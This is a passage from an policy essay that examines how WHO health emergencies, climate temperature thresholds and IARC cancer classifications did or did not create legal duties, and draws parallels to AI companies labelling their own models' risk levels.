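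Once the director-general declares an emergency, he issues "temporary recommendations", which the regulations define as non-binding advice. Governments often ignore them. In a 2017 study of the Ebola epidemic, Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare found that 58 countries, nearly a third of those they examined, had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's advice on travel.

The regulations do impose some binding duties. For example, a country whose travel restrictions go beyond WHO advice and significantly interfere with international traffic must report them to the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020 and recommended no travel restrictions. By 7 February, it knew of 72 countries that had imposed restrictions, only 23 of which had officially reported them. The duty was legally binding, but the WHO could not penalise countries that ignored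 it.

The emergency declaration also alarmed governments less than the word "pandemic", which at the time was not a category in the regulations. Many governments took drastic measures in the days after the WHO used the word for COVID-19 on 11 March, and an independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month. The rapid rise in deaths in Italy may have prompted these measures more than the word did. Still, some governments apparently did not understand that the WHO had already issued its highest formal alert.

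In 2024 countries therefore added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The amendments took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which had rejected them. The recommendations that come with the new level are still not binding.

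A second treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, would attach a firmer duty to the term. Countries adopted it in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Participating drug companies would sign contracts to supply the WHO with a target of 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply 10 million and donate at least 5 million of those. The director-general's decision would then directly cost companies money, which would give them a reason to dispute it.

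People can also take a label less seriously after it has been in use for a long time. The WHO declared polio an international emergency in 2014 and has renewed the declaration every few months for more than a decade. OpenAI's "Critical" label might weaken in the same way.

### Dangerous climate change

In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". They did not say how much warming was dangerous or appoint anyone to decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, has treated the answer as partly a value judgement.

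Governments took 23 years, until the Paris Agreement of 2015, to put a temperature limit into a climate treaty. European environment ministers adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and countries accepted it in UN negotiations in 2010. Small island states argued that 2°C of warming would submerge them. In the Paris Agreement, countries agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

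The Paris Agreement did not divide its temperature goal among countries. Each country must publish a climate plan and update it every five years, but chooses its own target. The Seoul commitments gave AI companies similar freedom, but outsiders can measure the Paris plans against a common number.

Judges have used that number to turn a general duty into a specific one. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court reasoned that European human rights law required the state to protect people from a serious threat to their lives and homes. It relied on scientists' estimate that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 to have a good chance of staying below 2°C. It also found that the Dutch government had accepted that range for years and could not properly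 explain why it now wanted to do less. The country roughly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced traffic and industrial activity in 2020.

The ICJ went further in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal because the countries in the Paris Agreement had repeatedly endorsed it in later decisions. It also held that each country's plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the goal, rejecting the view that countries may write whatever plan they like. As in the Bosnian case, this is mainly a duty of conduct, so a country that makes a serious effort does not break it just because the world gets warmer. An advisory opinion is not itself binding, but national courts can rely on the ICJ's reading of binding treaties.

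A global emissions target is hard to apply to a single company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit climate change, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a particular company must cut its emissions. A court trying to enforce a general duty of care against an AI company might have the same problem, because experts do not agree on how strong the safeguards for a given capability must be.

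### Cancer hazard groups

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, sorts substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 is "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A is "probably" carcinogenic, Group 2B is "possibly" carcinogenic, and Group 3 is for those it cannot classify. A working group of independent scientists reviews published studies and decides the classification. IARC states that it makes no recommendations about regulation.

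The groups describe hazard, or what a substance can do at some level of exposure. They do not measure risk, which depends on how potent the substance is and how much of it people take in. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, but the WHO has cited estimates that smoking causes about a million cancer deaths a year and diets high in processed meat about 34,000. OpenAI's "Critical" is also closer to a hazard label than to a measure of risk.

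California gave IARC's groups legal consequences. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, the state must keep a list of chemicals that cause cancer, and substances that IARC has identified as causing cancer in humans or animals are added more or less automatically. A business with at least ten employees must then warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed chemical, unless it can show that the exposure is too small to matter, which usually means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Private citizens can sue businesses that fail to warn, and those who sue keep a quarter of any penalty, so enforcement does not depend on the Attorney General alone.

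Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup weedkiller, shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. IARC put it in Group 2A in March 2015, and California listed it in July 2017. Its manufacturer, Monsanto, argued that the state could not hand such a decision to a foreign body, but a California appeals court rejected the argument in 2018.

The warning never became compulsory. A federal judge blocked the requirement in February 2018, five months before it was due to take effect, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2023 by two votes to one. Most regulators, including the US Environmental Protection Agency, had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The majority held that forcing companies to print a warning that was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial violated their freedom of speech. A law that made AI companies describe their models in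 alarming terms could face the same challenge if experts disagreed about the terms.

IARC's classification required nothing of anyone, and its larger effects came through lawsuits. People who had developed cancer after using Roundup sued Monsanto and cited the classification as evidence. In 2018 a jury awarded one of them $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20 million. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, agreed to pay roughly $10 billion to settle most of the claims, more than most regulators could have fined the company.

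### What the terms that led to duties had in common

| Term | How exact | Who applies it | What it formally requires | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Legal definition; intent is hard to prove | Courts; in the US, the secretary of state | Nothing from a US determination; the treaty duty starts at serious risk | Avoided over Rwanda; some political effects over Darfur |
| Famine | Three numerical thresholds | Expert committee, then governments and the UN | Nothing | Funding rose quickly for Somalia in 2011, rarely since |
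| International health emergency | General description | WHO director-general | Advice, plus a duty to report stricter travel measures | Many countries ignored both |
| Dangerous climate interference | None in 1992; 2°C and 1.5°C by 2015 | Nobody at first; later governments and courts | National plans, which the ICJ says must be adequate | Court orders against some governments |
| IARC cancer groups | Categories of evidence | Independent scientists | Nothing by themselves; a warning under Californian law | Thousands of lawsuits; glyphosate warning blocked |

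Precise thresholds did not create duties by themselves. Famine has the clearest thresholds in the table, but meeting them obliges nobody to send food. The 2°C figure was useful in the climate cases because the Dutch state already had a legal duty to protect its people, and the judges needed to know how much protection was enough.

Duties were more common where another law referred to the term, or where judges could use it to interpret an existing duty. Proposition 65 had relied on IARC's classifications for 29 years when IARC classified glyphosate, so the listing needed no new vote. The Pandemic Agreement would work in a similar way. SB 53 also gives legal force to terms set outside the statute, but each company writes the terms it must follow.

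Who could go to court also mattered. An environmental group, Urgenda, sued the Dutch government, and private citizens bring most Proposition 65 cases. But nobody can sue a donor for failing to respond to a famine declaration, and the WHO cannot fine a country that ignores its reporting rules.

Five well-known cases can't prove any of this, because they leave out alarming terms that people have forgotten, and the features overlap. Governments may also accept both a number and a duty because they already agree that a problem is serious, in which case neither one causes the other.

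None of these cases closely matches that of a company labeling its own product. A secretary of state who speaks of genocide is usually judging the conduct of another government, which the United States may be unable to stop. OpenAI can order a halt to work on its own model, so it has far less excuse for waiting. Nearly 200 governments negotiated the 1.5°C goal at length, and no single country can rewrite it, while a company can amend its framework at any time.

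The IARC scientists who classified glyphosate did not sell it, and IARC neither paid for California's warnings nor had to enforce them. The manufacturer fought the classification for years. If California based its warnings on companies' classifications of their own products, a company could avoid a warning by not classifying its product as hazardous. The WHO's director-general is also an outsider, but he relies on the affected countries for much of his information, as outside evaluators rely on AI companies.

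The closest parallel to an AI company rating its own model is a government that has to admit to a famine in its own territory. The government controls much of the evidence, may have helped to cause the famine, and expects to be blamed. Such governments usually resist using the word "famine". OpenAI and Anthropic have been more willing to apply a high label, but a "Critical" rating can be good publicity for a company, while a famine declaration is never good publicity for a government.
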